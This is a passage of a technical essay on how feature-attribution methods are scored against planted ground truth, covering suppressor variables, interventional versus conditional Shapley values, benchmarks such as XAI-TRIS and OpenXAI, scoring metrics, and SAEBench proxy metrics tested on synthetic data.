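- The pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, is the covariance between each input and the model's output. The output here is s, so the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.
- The Shapley value is an input's average contribution when the inputs are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. It needs a rule for what the model predicts when some inputs are still hidden. The interventional version fills them in with values from the data, ignoring the inputs already revealed. The conditional version uses only values that are plausible given those inputs.

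A sample with s = 2 and d = 1 has x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and an output of 2. In the interventional version, revealing x₁ always adds 3 and revealing x₂ always subtracts 1. In the conditional version, revealing x₁ first raises the expected output by 1.5, because half of the variance in x₁ is noise, and revealing x₂ then adds 0.5. In the other order, x₂ adds nothing and x₁ then adds 2. The averages over the two orders are 1.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

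The suppressor x₂ carries no information about the target on its own, but it becomes informative once x₁ is known. Conditional Shapley values therefore credit it too, as Wilming and colleagues found.

In the opposite case, the model ignores an input that is associated with the target. Suppose the target depends on x₁, the model outputs x₁, and x₂ is an unused input whose correlation with x₁ is 0.9. Both inputs have variance 1, and both equal 1 on the sample being explained.

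| Method | Credit to the suppressor | Credit to the unused copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 0 |
| Pattern | 0 | 0.9 |
| Interventional Shapley | −1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The gradient and the interventional Shapley value are right in both cases under model-based truth, and the pattern is right in both cases under data-based truth. The conditional Shapley value credits both inputs each time, so it is wrong in one case under either convention.

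The gradient also depends on units. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example with arbitrary coefficients, so the suppressor's weight can exceed the informative input's. If x₂ records only half the noise, the best model is x₁ − 2x₂, and the gradient gives the suppressor twice as much credit as x₁. But the interventional Shapley value on the sample above is still −1.

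The better convention depends on what the user wants to know. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts epilepsy and might use a probe in a healthy brain region to cancel noise. A doctor who took the attribution as a map of diseased tissue would be misled. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that an explanation may also suggest changing a suppressor to change the prediction, even though this would not affect the real target.

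An engineer maintaining the same model needs to know about the probe. If the sensor for x₂ in the example broke and always read 0, the model would output s + d. Its error would have the same variance as the target, so it would do no better than always guessing the average.

### XAI-TRIS and its answer list

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built an image benchmark on data-based truth. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains a T-shaped or L-shaped figure, or both, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

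- In the linear task, a T in one corner marks one class and an L in the opposite corner marks the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions but multiplies the shapes with the background.
- In the rigid task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

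The ground truth is the set of pixels in the shapes. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes both possible shape positions, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. Smoothing the background noise creates suppressors, because background pixels next to a shape then carry information about the noise inside it.

The benchmark has three scores. Precision is the share of the k top-ranked pixels that are in the ground truth, where k is the number of ground-truth pixels. The earth mover's distance measures how far the importance would have to move across the image to match the ground truth. Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on ground-truth pixels.

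Importance mass accuracy and precision differ in how they treat a model that uses only some of the listed pixels, which Clark and colleagues say should count as equally correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pixels are on the list and the model uses 20 of them. Method A gives equal importance to those 20 and none to the rest. Method B gives 1.1 to all 100 listed pixels and 1.0 to 100 background pixels. On importance mass accuracy, A scores 100% and B scores 52%. On precision, B scores 100% and A scores about 27%, because the other 80 pixels in A's top 100 are chosen at random from those it gave no importance.

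In 2023, Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on three types of network and found no overall winner. Smoothing the backgrounds lowered most scores. PatternNet, which extends the pattern to deep networks, and its relative PatternAttribution did best on XOR but worse when the shapes moved around. On the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter beat nearly every attribution method.

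An edge filter doesn't use the model, so it would produce the same map for a network that had learned nothing. It can win because the ground truth describes the images. Clark and colleagues also worry that equally accurate networks produced very different maps. If the ground truth described the model, those differences could be correct, because the networks may use different pixels.

The XOR task also exposes a problem with defining importance by association. Each shape is bright and dark equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Applied one pixel at a time, the definition would count no pixels as important. Clark and colleagues' wording avoids this by also accepting pixels linked to the target "by construction".

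Under that clause, the designer decides. Suppose the signal s and the noise d are each either +1 or −1, with x₁ = s · d and x₂ = d. One designer might call x₂ a suppressor that removes the noise from x₁. Another might generate exactly the same data by planting x₁ and x₂ as random signs and defining the target as their product, which is an XOR task with two important inputs.

### Later attempts to remove suppressors

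Gjølbye and colleagues extend the pattern to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a linear approximation to the model near the sample, as LIME does, and then measures how each input varies with the approximation's output among nearby samples. They use the model's output instead of the true label because using the label would produce an explanation of the task, not the model.

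An example with three inputs, s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, illustrates the problem. The class is the sign of s₁s₂. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradients are in the ratio −1 : 1 : 2, so the suppressor, d, gets twice as much credit as either of the others. PatternLocal is supposed to give it exactly zero, however nearby samples are weighted.

However, the proof uses covariances from the whole dataset, and these change when nearby samples get more weight. In the two-input example, with a bell-shaped weighting of width h, the suppressor's credit is 1/(1 + h²) times that of x₁, which is 50% at h = 1 and about 1% at h = 10. A very local explanation therefore approaches the gradient and gives the suppressor substantial credit again.

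On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except that edge filters matched or beat it on the rigid task with smoothed backgrounds. On brain scans with artificial lesions, where edges were less clear, the edge filters lost their advantage. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method against the planted answers on separate images, which makes the comparison fairer, but a user with a real model has no planted answers for choosing h.

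Another approach removes the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied five whitening or related transforms to 8 × 8 versions of the images with smoothed backgrounds. The best three raised the average score across methods and tasks almost to the level for unsmoothed noise, though the gains varied by method and network.

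The two-input example suggests why this helps and what the drawback is. Sphering, one of the three best transforms, turns the second input into (3x₂ − x₁)/√5. The best model's weights on the new inputs are 0.89 and −0.45, so the second input has half the weight of the first. But the second input now contains part of the signal through x₁, so it is no longer a pure suppressor. For a linear model on whitened inputs, the gradient and the pattern are identical, but both describe mixtures of the original variables.

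### Making sure that the model uses the planted feature

Ground truth defined from the data doesn't show which inputs a trained model relies on. If a third input x₃ also equals d, then x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₃ and x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2 all predict perfectly. These three models give x₂ and x₃ different weights, but the pattern is the same for all of them because their outputs are the same.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out that the designers of an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds assumed a model trained on it used only the background. A model could also be accurate using only the animal, or using both.

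Zhou and colleagues change the labels to force a model to rely on a planted feature. They take photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add an artifact, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label. A model that doesn't use the artifact can't have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. When r = 0.5, the bird doesn't help predict the label, so a model that doesn't use the artifact has about a 1 in 10⁴⁴ chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right.

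They trained 100 models at r = 0.5 and examined the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. They scored each method by the share of total importance inside the area that the artifact could change, which is the same calculation as importance mass accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to 100%. The best, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, averaged 69% when the area covered 40% of the image. Random importance would have scored 40%.

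In a test on beer reviews where only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label, these words made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of a model's attention weights. Models that select a few words as a rationale did almost perfectly on this test. But when one half of each review had articles that didn't predict the label, these models often selected those articles too.

The accuracy argument proves that a model uses the altered area, but not that it uses only that area. To judge whether part of a photograph has been brightened, for example, a model may compare that part with the rest of the scene. The surrounding pixels are then suppressors, and a method that credits them loses points even though the model uses them. In the two-input example, an accurate model must use x₁, but a gradient that describes the model perfectly gives x₁ only half of the importance. In such cases,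 expecting a score of 100% again defines the true attribution by the data rather than the model. The objection is weaker for an opaque watermark, which a model can recognise without the rest of the image.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) mainly argue that several models can fit the same data equally well, so true attributions derived from the data can be trusted only if the designer also fixes the model. They therefore build most of their models by hand. For example, one of their generators comes with a classifier in which some inputs add the same amount to every class's score. These inputs cannot affect the predicted probabilities, so a method should give them no credit.

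This works well for inputs that have no effect, but knowing the model exactly does not determine how to divide credit among the inputs that do have one. For the model x₁ − x₂, the interventional Shapley values on the earlier sample are 3 and −1, while the conditional ones are 1.75 and 0.25.

### The dispute over Shapley values

According to the 2026 taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional values for almost all uses, arguing that using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for risk management. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application.

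The main argument against conditional values is that they credit inputs the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four variables, including age and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the other variables were rated less important. The attributions therefore depended on which unused variables the researchers included.

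Defenders of conditional values can reply that crediting an input the model doesn't use is sometimes useful. A lender might drop a sensitive variable, such as ethnicity, from a model that can still infer it from an applicant's address. Conditional values can reveal its indirect influence. However, Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies, without mixing them with the inputs the model uses.

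Critics of interventional values object that computing them involves running the model on impossible inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models x₁ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ then give the same output on every real sample. When both inputs are 1, the interventional values are 1 and 0 for the first model but 100 and −99 for the second. The conditional values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models.

Supporters of interventional values can answer that the models do differ. If a fault changed x₂ from 1 to 0.9, the first model's output would stay at 1, while the second's would jump to 10.9. This answer is good for a simple formula whose behaviour on unusual inputs matters to the user, but weaker for a neural network, whose output on input combinations absent from its training data may be arbitrary.

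Conditional values also have a practical drawback. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which finds serious problems with both versions, notes that conditional values require a further model of how the inputs depend on one another. Errors in that model make the attributions wrong too.

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments, and each version of Shapley values did better in one. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They then reset each applicant's inputs to the average, starting with the input that the Shapley values ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when the interventional values set the order.

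That result was close to guaranteed. For a linear model with weights βᵢ, the interventional Shapley value is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the input's average. Resetting the input changes the predicted log odds by exactly this amount. The experiment shows that interventional values answer the bank's question about its own model, but a score based on resetting inputs one by one could hardly have favoured the other version.

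The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes as causes, summed their values and added noise to create an artificial drug response, and trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep only one of several correlated inputs. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 planted genes at every position in the ranking.

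Suppose gene A is a cause of the response and gene B is only correlated with A, at 0.9. If the Lasso keeps only B, A gets no credit under interventional values but gets 45% under conditional values on a sample where both genes are equally far above average. If the Lasso keeps only A, interventional values correctly credit A alone, while conditional values wrongly credit B as well. The results suggest that the first case mattered more in this data. The answer list is also stricter than Wilming and colleagues' definition, because it counts B as a false positive even though B is associated with the response.

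When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs, interventional values recovered about as many planted genes as conditional values had for the Lasso. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. The experiment therefore can't show that conditional values are generally better for discovery, because the result depends on the model being explained.

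A benchmark can also treat one kind of Shapley value as the truth. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, which defines its scores with conditional expectations. The library can calculate these exactly because its designers know the distribution of the synthetic data. One score is the correlation between a method's attributions and the true Shapley values. The library also offers interventional versions, and Liu and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues' advice on when to use each.

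Choosing conditional or interventional values as the ground truth can decide which method wins. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 0.3x₃, where x₂ is an unused input with a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and x₃ is independent of both. When all three inputs are 1 and their averages are 0, the conditional values are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.3, and the interventional values are 1, 0 and 0.3. If methods are scored by their correlation with the ground truth, a method that calculates interventional values perfectly would score 1 on this sample against the interventional values but 0.59 against the conditional ones. The scores would be reversed for a perfect conditional method.

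## Scoring attributions when the model is fully known

More than one attribution can be correct even when a benchmark designer writes the model by hand. Suppose the model is f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, so the output is 7. Ranking the inputs by coefficient puts x₁ first (3 versus 1), but ranking them by contribution to the output puts x₂ first (4 versus 3).

Calculating a contribution also requires a baseline, the input values treated as a neutral starting point. x₂ contributes 4 when its baseline is 0. If x₂ is usually about 3.5, the designer might prefer a baseline of (0, 3.5). Then x₁ still contributes 3, but x₂ contributes only 0.5.

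| Truth | x₁ | x₂ | Methods that reproduce it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 3 | 1 | gradient |
| Contributions from (0, 0) | 3 | 4 | gradient times input; integrated gradients and Shapley values with this baseline |
| Contributions from (0, 3.5) | 3 | 0.5 | integrated gradients and Shapley values with this baseline |

All four methods follow their own definitions perfectly here, so the designer's choice of truth decides which of them is wrong.

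### Integrated gradients and interactions

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

In a linear model the gradient is constant, so integrated gradients gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2026) describes gradient times input as a special case of integrated gradients that samples a single point on the path from the baseline to the input.

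When inputs interact, methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For f = x₁x₂² at (1, 1), measured from (0, 0), the answers are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change in output when one input is set to 0 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the model's output of 1 among its inputs, but the model does not determine whether the squared input should get a larger share.

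Cai and colleagues give a harder case, f = (x₁ − x₂)², again at (1, 1) and from (0, 0). The two inputs are equal all along the path, so the gradient is zero and integrated gradients gives neither input any credit. Shapley values are zero too, because each input adds 1 if revealed first and subtracts 1 if revealed second, which averages to zero. Yet setting either input to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues count the zeros as a failure, since both inputs influence the output. A designer who wanted attributions to explain the change in output from the baseline could accept them, because that change is zero here.

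### One truth for every input or one for each

The benchmark *OpenXAI* (2022) uses the coefficients of a logistic regression as its ground truth. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability p. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the coefficients, so on every input it ranks the variables in the same order as the ground truth. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, report that methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, came closer to OpenXAI's ground truth than LIME and SHAP did.

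They object that the coefficients are the same for every input, whereas LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time. They instead use wⱼxⱼ as the ground truth, which is the amount that variable j adds to the output of a linear regression or to the log odds of a logistic one. The two ground truths disagree fairly often. If x₁ and x₂ in the opening example were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal spread, x₂ would contribute more than x₁ on about 20% of inputs. On those inputs, OpenXAI's convention would count the top variable as wrong for a method that calculated contributions perfectly.

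The main reason for testing on such simple models is what Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls the blame problem. When an attribution on a trained network disagrees with the planted answer, the method may have misdescribed the network, or the network may never have learned the planted rule. Rahnama finds the same ambiguity in tests that remove inputs, randomise a model's weights or rely on human judgement. Reading the ground truth off an interpretable model removes the uncertainty about what the model learned, but the score still depends on the convention. In the opening example, a benchmark with (3, 4) as its ground truth would mark SHAP's (3, 0.5) wrong, although SHAP had only used a different baseline.

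This may have happened in the experiments by Rahnama and colleagues, which covered 40 tabular datasets. On the 20 linear regressions, the mean rank correlation with the truth was 0.89 for LIME and 0.92 for SHAP. On the 20 logistic regressions it was only 0.26 and 0.21. Their published results show a sharp split between the datasets:

| Logistic regression | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 datasets without categorical variables | 0.84 | 0.68 |
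| 14 datasets with categorical variables | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Rahnama and colleagues also connect low accuracy with categorical variables, but part of SHAP's drop could come from the baseline. They standardised the numerical variables to have an average of zero, so the benchmark's ground truth, wx, equals the Shapley value w(x − μ), where μ is the average. They coded categories as 0 or 1, so the average is not zero. Suppose 30% of people rent their home and renting has a weight of 2. For someone who doesn't rent, the benchmark's ground truth is 0, but the exact Shapley value is 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6. Rescoring SHAP against w(x − μ) would show how much of its drop comes from the baseline. The baseline would not obviously explain why LIME dropped just as far.

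### Converting methods to the same baseline

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoid this problem by converting each method's output before scoring it. Their models are sums of terms, each depending on one or more inputs, so the contribution of every term is known exactly. SHAP measures contributions relative to their averages, so they add the averages back. In the opening example, this turns (3, 0.5) into (3, 4). LIME fits its coefficients to standardised inputs, so they divide each coefficient by the input's standard deviation and multiply by the input's value. If the standard deviations were 1 and 5, LIME's coefficients would be (3, 5). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 1), and multiplying by the input values gives (3, 4).

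After conversion, LIME and SHAP can both get a perfect score on a linear model, but SHAP still scores better on curved terms. For the term x² at x = 3, the true contribution is 9, and the converted Shapley value is exactly 9. A perfect local slope is 6, so LIME's converted value is 6 × 3 = 18, and its intercept offsets the extra 9.

For terms with several inputs, Carmichael and Scheirer compare the total credit a method gives to those inputs with the term's contribution. On x₁x₂², integrated gradients and Shapley values would both count as correct, but so would a method that gave all the credit to x₁. The rule avoids choosing an arbitrary split, but it doesn't penalize a bad one. A method could even score well by grouping all the inputs together, so Carmichael and Scheirer also report how closely the method's terms match the model's.

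One study tested five attribution methods on 2,000 synthetic models. SHAP did best, and every method got worse as the models had more interactions. LIME failed to explain many of the models, and its average leaves those out. Among the models with many inputs, it succeeded only on the simpler ones, so it appeared to improve as the number of inputs grew.

On three real tabular datasets, SHAP's cosine distance from the truth was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. SHAPR, which estimates conditional Shapley values, did worse than SHAP. On an additive model of Boston house prices, for example, SHAPR's distance was 0.111 and SHAP's was 0.001. Carmichael and Scheirer's convention makes this result likely, because conditional values for correlated inputs generally can't match contributions read off the model. They nevertheless find it surprising.

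### Truth from changing the input

Another way to get ground truth from the model is to change part of the input and record how much the output changes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) applies this to trained models, so the ground truth reflects what the model learned, whether or not it is correct. The designer still has to decide how large the change should be.

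Their tabular data has three inputs between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and they define an input's true attribution as the effect of lowering it by one step. They count it as an advantage that this needs no external baseline, but in effect it uses a baseline one step away from the input. For 3x₁ + x₂, the true attributions are 0.03 and 0.01, which are the coefficients scaled down by 100. For any smooth model, the effect of so small a step is almost exactly proportional to the gradient, which probably explains why the gradient method won. Its similarity to the truth was 0.980 out of 1, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients and 0.601 for SHAP, both of which measured from zero.

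The difference can be large. Their labels depend on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

At x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.5, the first term adds 0.5 to the sum and the third adds 0.09. But the first term's curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₃ by one step changes the sum about 23 times as much as lowering x₁ by one step. If the network follows the sum, x₃ therefore ranks far above x₁ when the ground truth is the effect of one step, and far below it when the ground truth is measured from zero.

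On images, they remove much larger units: whole parts of artificial bird silhouettes, such as the beak or the tail. The ground-truth score for each part is the drop in the network's output when that part is removed. If either the wings or the tail were enough to identify a species, removing only one of them would not change the output, so both would get zero credit.

Every pixel then receives the full importance of its part, so larger parts get more weight. If removing a 50-pixel beak lowers the output by 0.8 and removing a 2,000-pixel body lowers it by 0.1, the total importance is 40 for the beak's pixels and 200 for the body's. A method that highlighted only the beak would therefore miss five sixths of the planted importance.

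### Mass, rank and top-k scores

Once the designer has fixed the true attributions, the score can still change the winner. Suppose three of five variables matter, and two methods give these attributions:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Method A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Method B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mass score is the importance mass accuracy from XAI-TRIS. Top-k overlap works like the precision score in that benchmark, but the designer can choose any k and counts only the k most important variables as correct. Similarity, the score in the bird study, is the sum of the smaller of the two attributions for each variable, after both sets are scaled to add up to 1.

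| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on the true variables | 90% | 70% |
| Similarity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Top-3 overlap | 33% | 100% |
| Rank correlation | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Method A finds the one variable that accounts for 80% of the importance and misses the other two, much like a dictionary that recovers only common features. It wins when larger attributions count for more, but loses when each true variable counts equally. The comparison with dictionaries is inexact because the mass score weights variables by the method's own attributions rather than their true importance. A method that assigned all its attribution to x₂ would score 100% on mass, although x₂ has only 10% of the true importance. The choice of k also matters, because A and B tie at k = 1.

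Scores with the same name can differ. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines rank agreement as the number of top-k variables with exactly the same rank in both lists. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), which describes OpenXAI's scores, defines rank agreement as a correlation between the two rank orders. Suppose a method puts the least important of ten variables first and leaves the others in the right order. No variable keeps its rank, so the first definition gives zero, but the second gives a rank correlation of 0.45, and the method orders 80% of pairs correctly.

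Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found such a reversal on the bird silhouettes. Besides similarity, they used AUC and KL divergence. AUC is roughly the chance that an important pixel outscores a randomly chosen one. KL divergence, for which lower is better, heavily penalises giving almost no importance to important pixels.

| | Similarity | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
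| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME ranked last of six methods on similarity but first on the other two scores. It divides the image into patches that separate the bird from the background, which is enough for a high AUC even if it assigns importance to the wrong parts of the bird. The ranking varied less across scores on time series made from the birds' outlines. RISE, which masks random stretches of the input, came first on all three scores, and LIME came second.

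### Order, direction and distance

Other scores compare attributions as vectors. Suppose the true attributions are (3, 4), one method returns (6, 8) and another returns (3.6, 3.5). The first method ranks the two features correctly and has a perfect cosine similarity, but it is 5 units from the truth. The second ranks them in the wrong order but wins on Euclidean distance because it is only about 0.8 units away.

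Rahnama's paper on the blame problem warns that such choices can change the winner, but its example doesn't show this. It says that one attribution scores best on Euclidean and cosine similarity and another scores best on rank correlation. The values it prints as Euclidean similarities are really distances, where smaller is better, so the same attribution scores best on all three measures.

Better evidence comes from the 20 logistic regressions of Rahnama and colleagues, where each score has a different winner:

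| | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.253 |
| Euclidean similarity | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.484 |

Local permutation importance (LPI) replaces a variable's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the model's output. When the output is a weighted sum of the variables, as the log odds are here, the average change is w(μ − x), where w is the variable's weight, μ is its mean in those other rows, and x is its original value. This is the Shapley value with its sign reversed. Rahnama and colleagues compared absolute values, so SHAP and LPI should have scored almost the same if they used the same background data. Much of the gap between their scores probably comes from how the researchers ran the methods. On linear regressions, SHAP won on all three scores.

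Carmichael and Scheirer found a smaller reversal on their synthetic models. SHAP was best on both cosine and Euclidean distance, but LIME and MAPLE, which both fit local linear models, swapped ranks between the two distances.

### Signs

A designer also has to decide whether a negative attribution counts as important. Suppose the true attributions are (3, −2, 1), method A returns (3, 2, 1) and method B returns (2, −3, 1). Both methods put the right two variables in their top two by magnitude. A orders them correctly but gets one sign wrong, so it wins on rank agreement, 100% to 0%. B gets both signs right but reverses the order, so it wins on OpenXAI's sign agreement, 100% to 50%. A wins 50% to 0% on OpenXAI's signed rank agreement, which requires a variable's rank and sign to both be right.

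An attribution's sign can also depend on which output it explains. Suppose a classifier has three classes with equal raw scores, and a feature adds 1 to the score for "cat" and 2 to each of the others. The feature's attribution is positive for the "cat" score but negative for the probability of "cat", which falls from 33% to 16%. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor.

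Cai and colleagues argue that the signs of attributions distort a popular test called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest attributions, retrains the network and treats a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of a better method. This leaves in place pixels with strongly negative attributions, which may still show the object. With 90% of pixels deleted on three image datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random deletion. Integrated gradients ranked first of the three methods on one dataset and last on another. When Cai and colleagues instead kept the pixels with the highest attributions, integrated gradients ranked first on all three datasets.

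These datasets have no planted truth, so Cai and colleagues judge the new test partly by whether it agrees with theory, which they think favours integrated gradients. The test is therefore weak evidence for integrated gradients, though it can still count against the method. In a version that updates only the network's final layer, integrated gradients was barely distinguishable from random on an image transformer.

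### How far rankings move on real images

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, measures how much rankings of attribution methods depend on the test setup. Its Meta-Rank benchmark ranks eight methods in 26 combinations of network, image dataset and pixel-removal order. It scores methods by how removing pixels affects a network's accuracy, not against a planted truth, so it can't show which ranking is right when rankings differ between settings.

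They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

| What changed | Strongly correlated rankings |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 comparisons |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

Rankings barely changed between later stages of training the same network, so they are not simply random. Gradient times input came first overall, but its lead over second-place integrated gradients corresponds to winning about 56% of the combinations, so the order of the top two means little.

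Some of the movement between networks may be real, because a method could describe one network better than another. Such a difference can't explain the disagreement between removal orders, which test the same attributions on the same network. One order removes the most important pixels first and rewards a fast loss of accuracy, while the other removes the least important first and rewards a slow loss. A method can be good at finding the few pixels that matter most and still be bad at recognising the ones that don't.

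## What planted truth can show about proxy metrics and real models

The proxy metrics that Chanin checks against planted truth come from SAEBench, the standard suite for SAEs on language models. Three of its metrics can run on synthetic data:

- Sparse probing picks the k latents that best separate two groups of samples, such as French and other texts. It trains a classifier on those latents alone and reports the accuracy.
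- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male. It switches off the N latents most associated with the irrelevant attribute, here gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It switches off the N latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this damages that classifier than the others.

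Two other metrics need real text or a real model. In autointerp, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent fires. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can edit one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

### An oracle that loses to trained SAEs

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five variants at seven values of L0. He added the perfect oracle from the first section and three deliberately broken SAEs, two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder. The 92 probing tasks test whether a planted feature, or a combination of two or three, is firing. The combinations account for human concepts that span several features. For example, "the letter L" might cover separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter.

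The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs agrees with their ranking on planted truth. The tasks involve only the 4,096 most frequent features.

| Metric | Rank correlation with matched cosine | Rank correlation with firing F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
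| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs had higher SCR scores than the oracle at the standard setting of N = 10, where SCR looks acceptable in this table. This ranking is hard to defend because SCR is supposed to reward an SAE for isolating an attribute in a few latents, and the oracle isolates each of its features in exactly one.

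Part of the reason may be that SCR switches off a fixed number of latents, N. If the irrelevant attribute is a single planted feature, the oracle has one latent for it, so at N = 10 the other nine latents that SCR switches off represent other features. At N = 500, nearly all the latents it switches off represent other features, which may also explain why better SAEs get lower scores there. However, each run used only 9 to 12 pairs of features, so the exact count of 11 could easily change with other pairs.

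### When the verdict depends on the truth

Chanin counts a metric as valid if it tracks either matched cosine or firing F1, which gives every metric two chances to pass. TPP at N = 500 passes when judged against matched cosine but fails badly against firing F1. The same is true of sparse probing on single features. The oracle test avoids having to choose between the two measures, because the oracle scores perfectly on both.

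Sparse probing probably agrees with matched cosine because its classifier learns a cutoff for each latent, so weak false firings barely lower its score, and matched cosine doesn't depend on firing at all. Both scores may also tend to rise with L0, in which case some of the 0.87 correlation would reflect L0 rather than quality. Calculating the correlation separately at each L0 would show how much.

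Sparse probing can be an insensitive test even when the correlation is good. At k = 16, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features, although their matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also broke a published SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B in two ways:

| | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
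| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and autointerp never use the decoder, so they cannot detect the shuffle. SCR and TPP, the two metrics that Chanin tells researchers to avoid, both detect it. Matched cosine also fails to detect it, so a validity check based on matched cosine alone would not expose this weakness in sparse probing.

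Evidence from a real model, as well as from planted truth, counts against SCR and TPP. Chanin tracked four SAEs as they trained on Gemma 2 2B. As training went on, TPP scores at N = 50 or more fell for all four, and SCR scores at N = 10 fell for two. A metric that usually gives higher scores to a less trained SAE is suspect whatever the true features are.

### Changing the synthetic model

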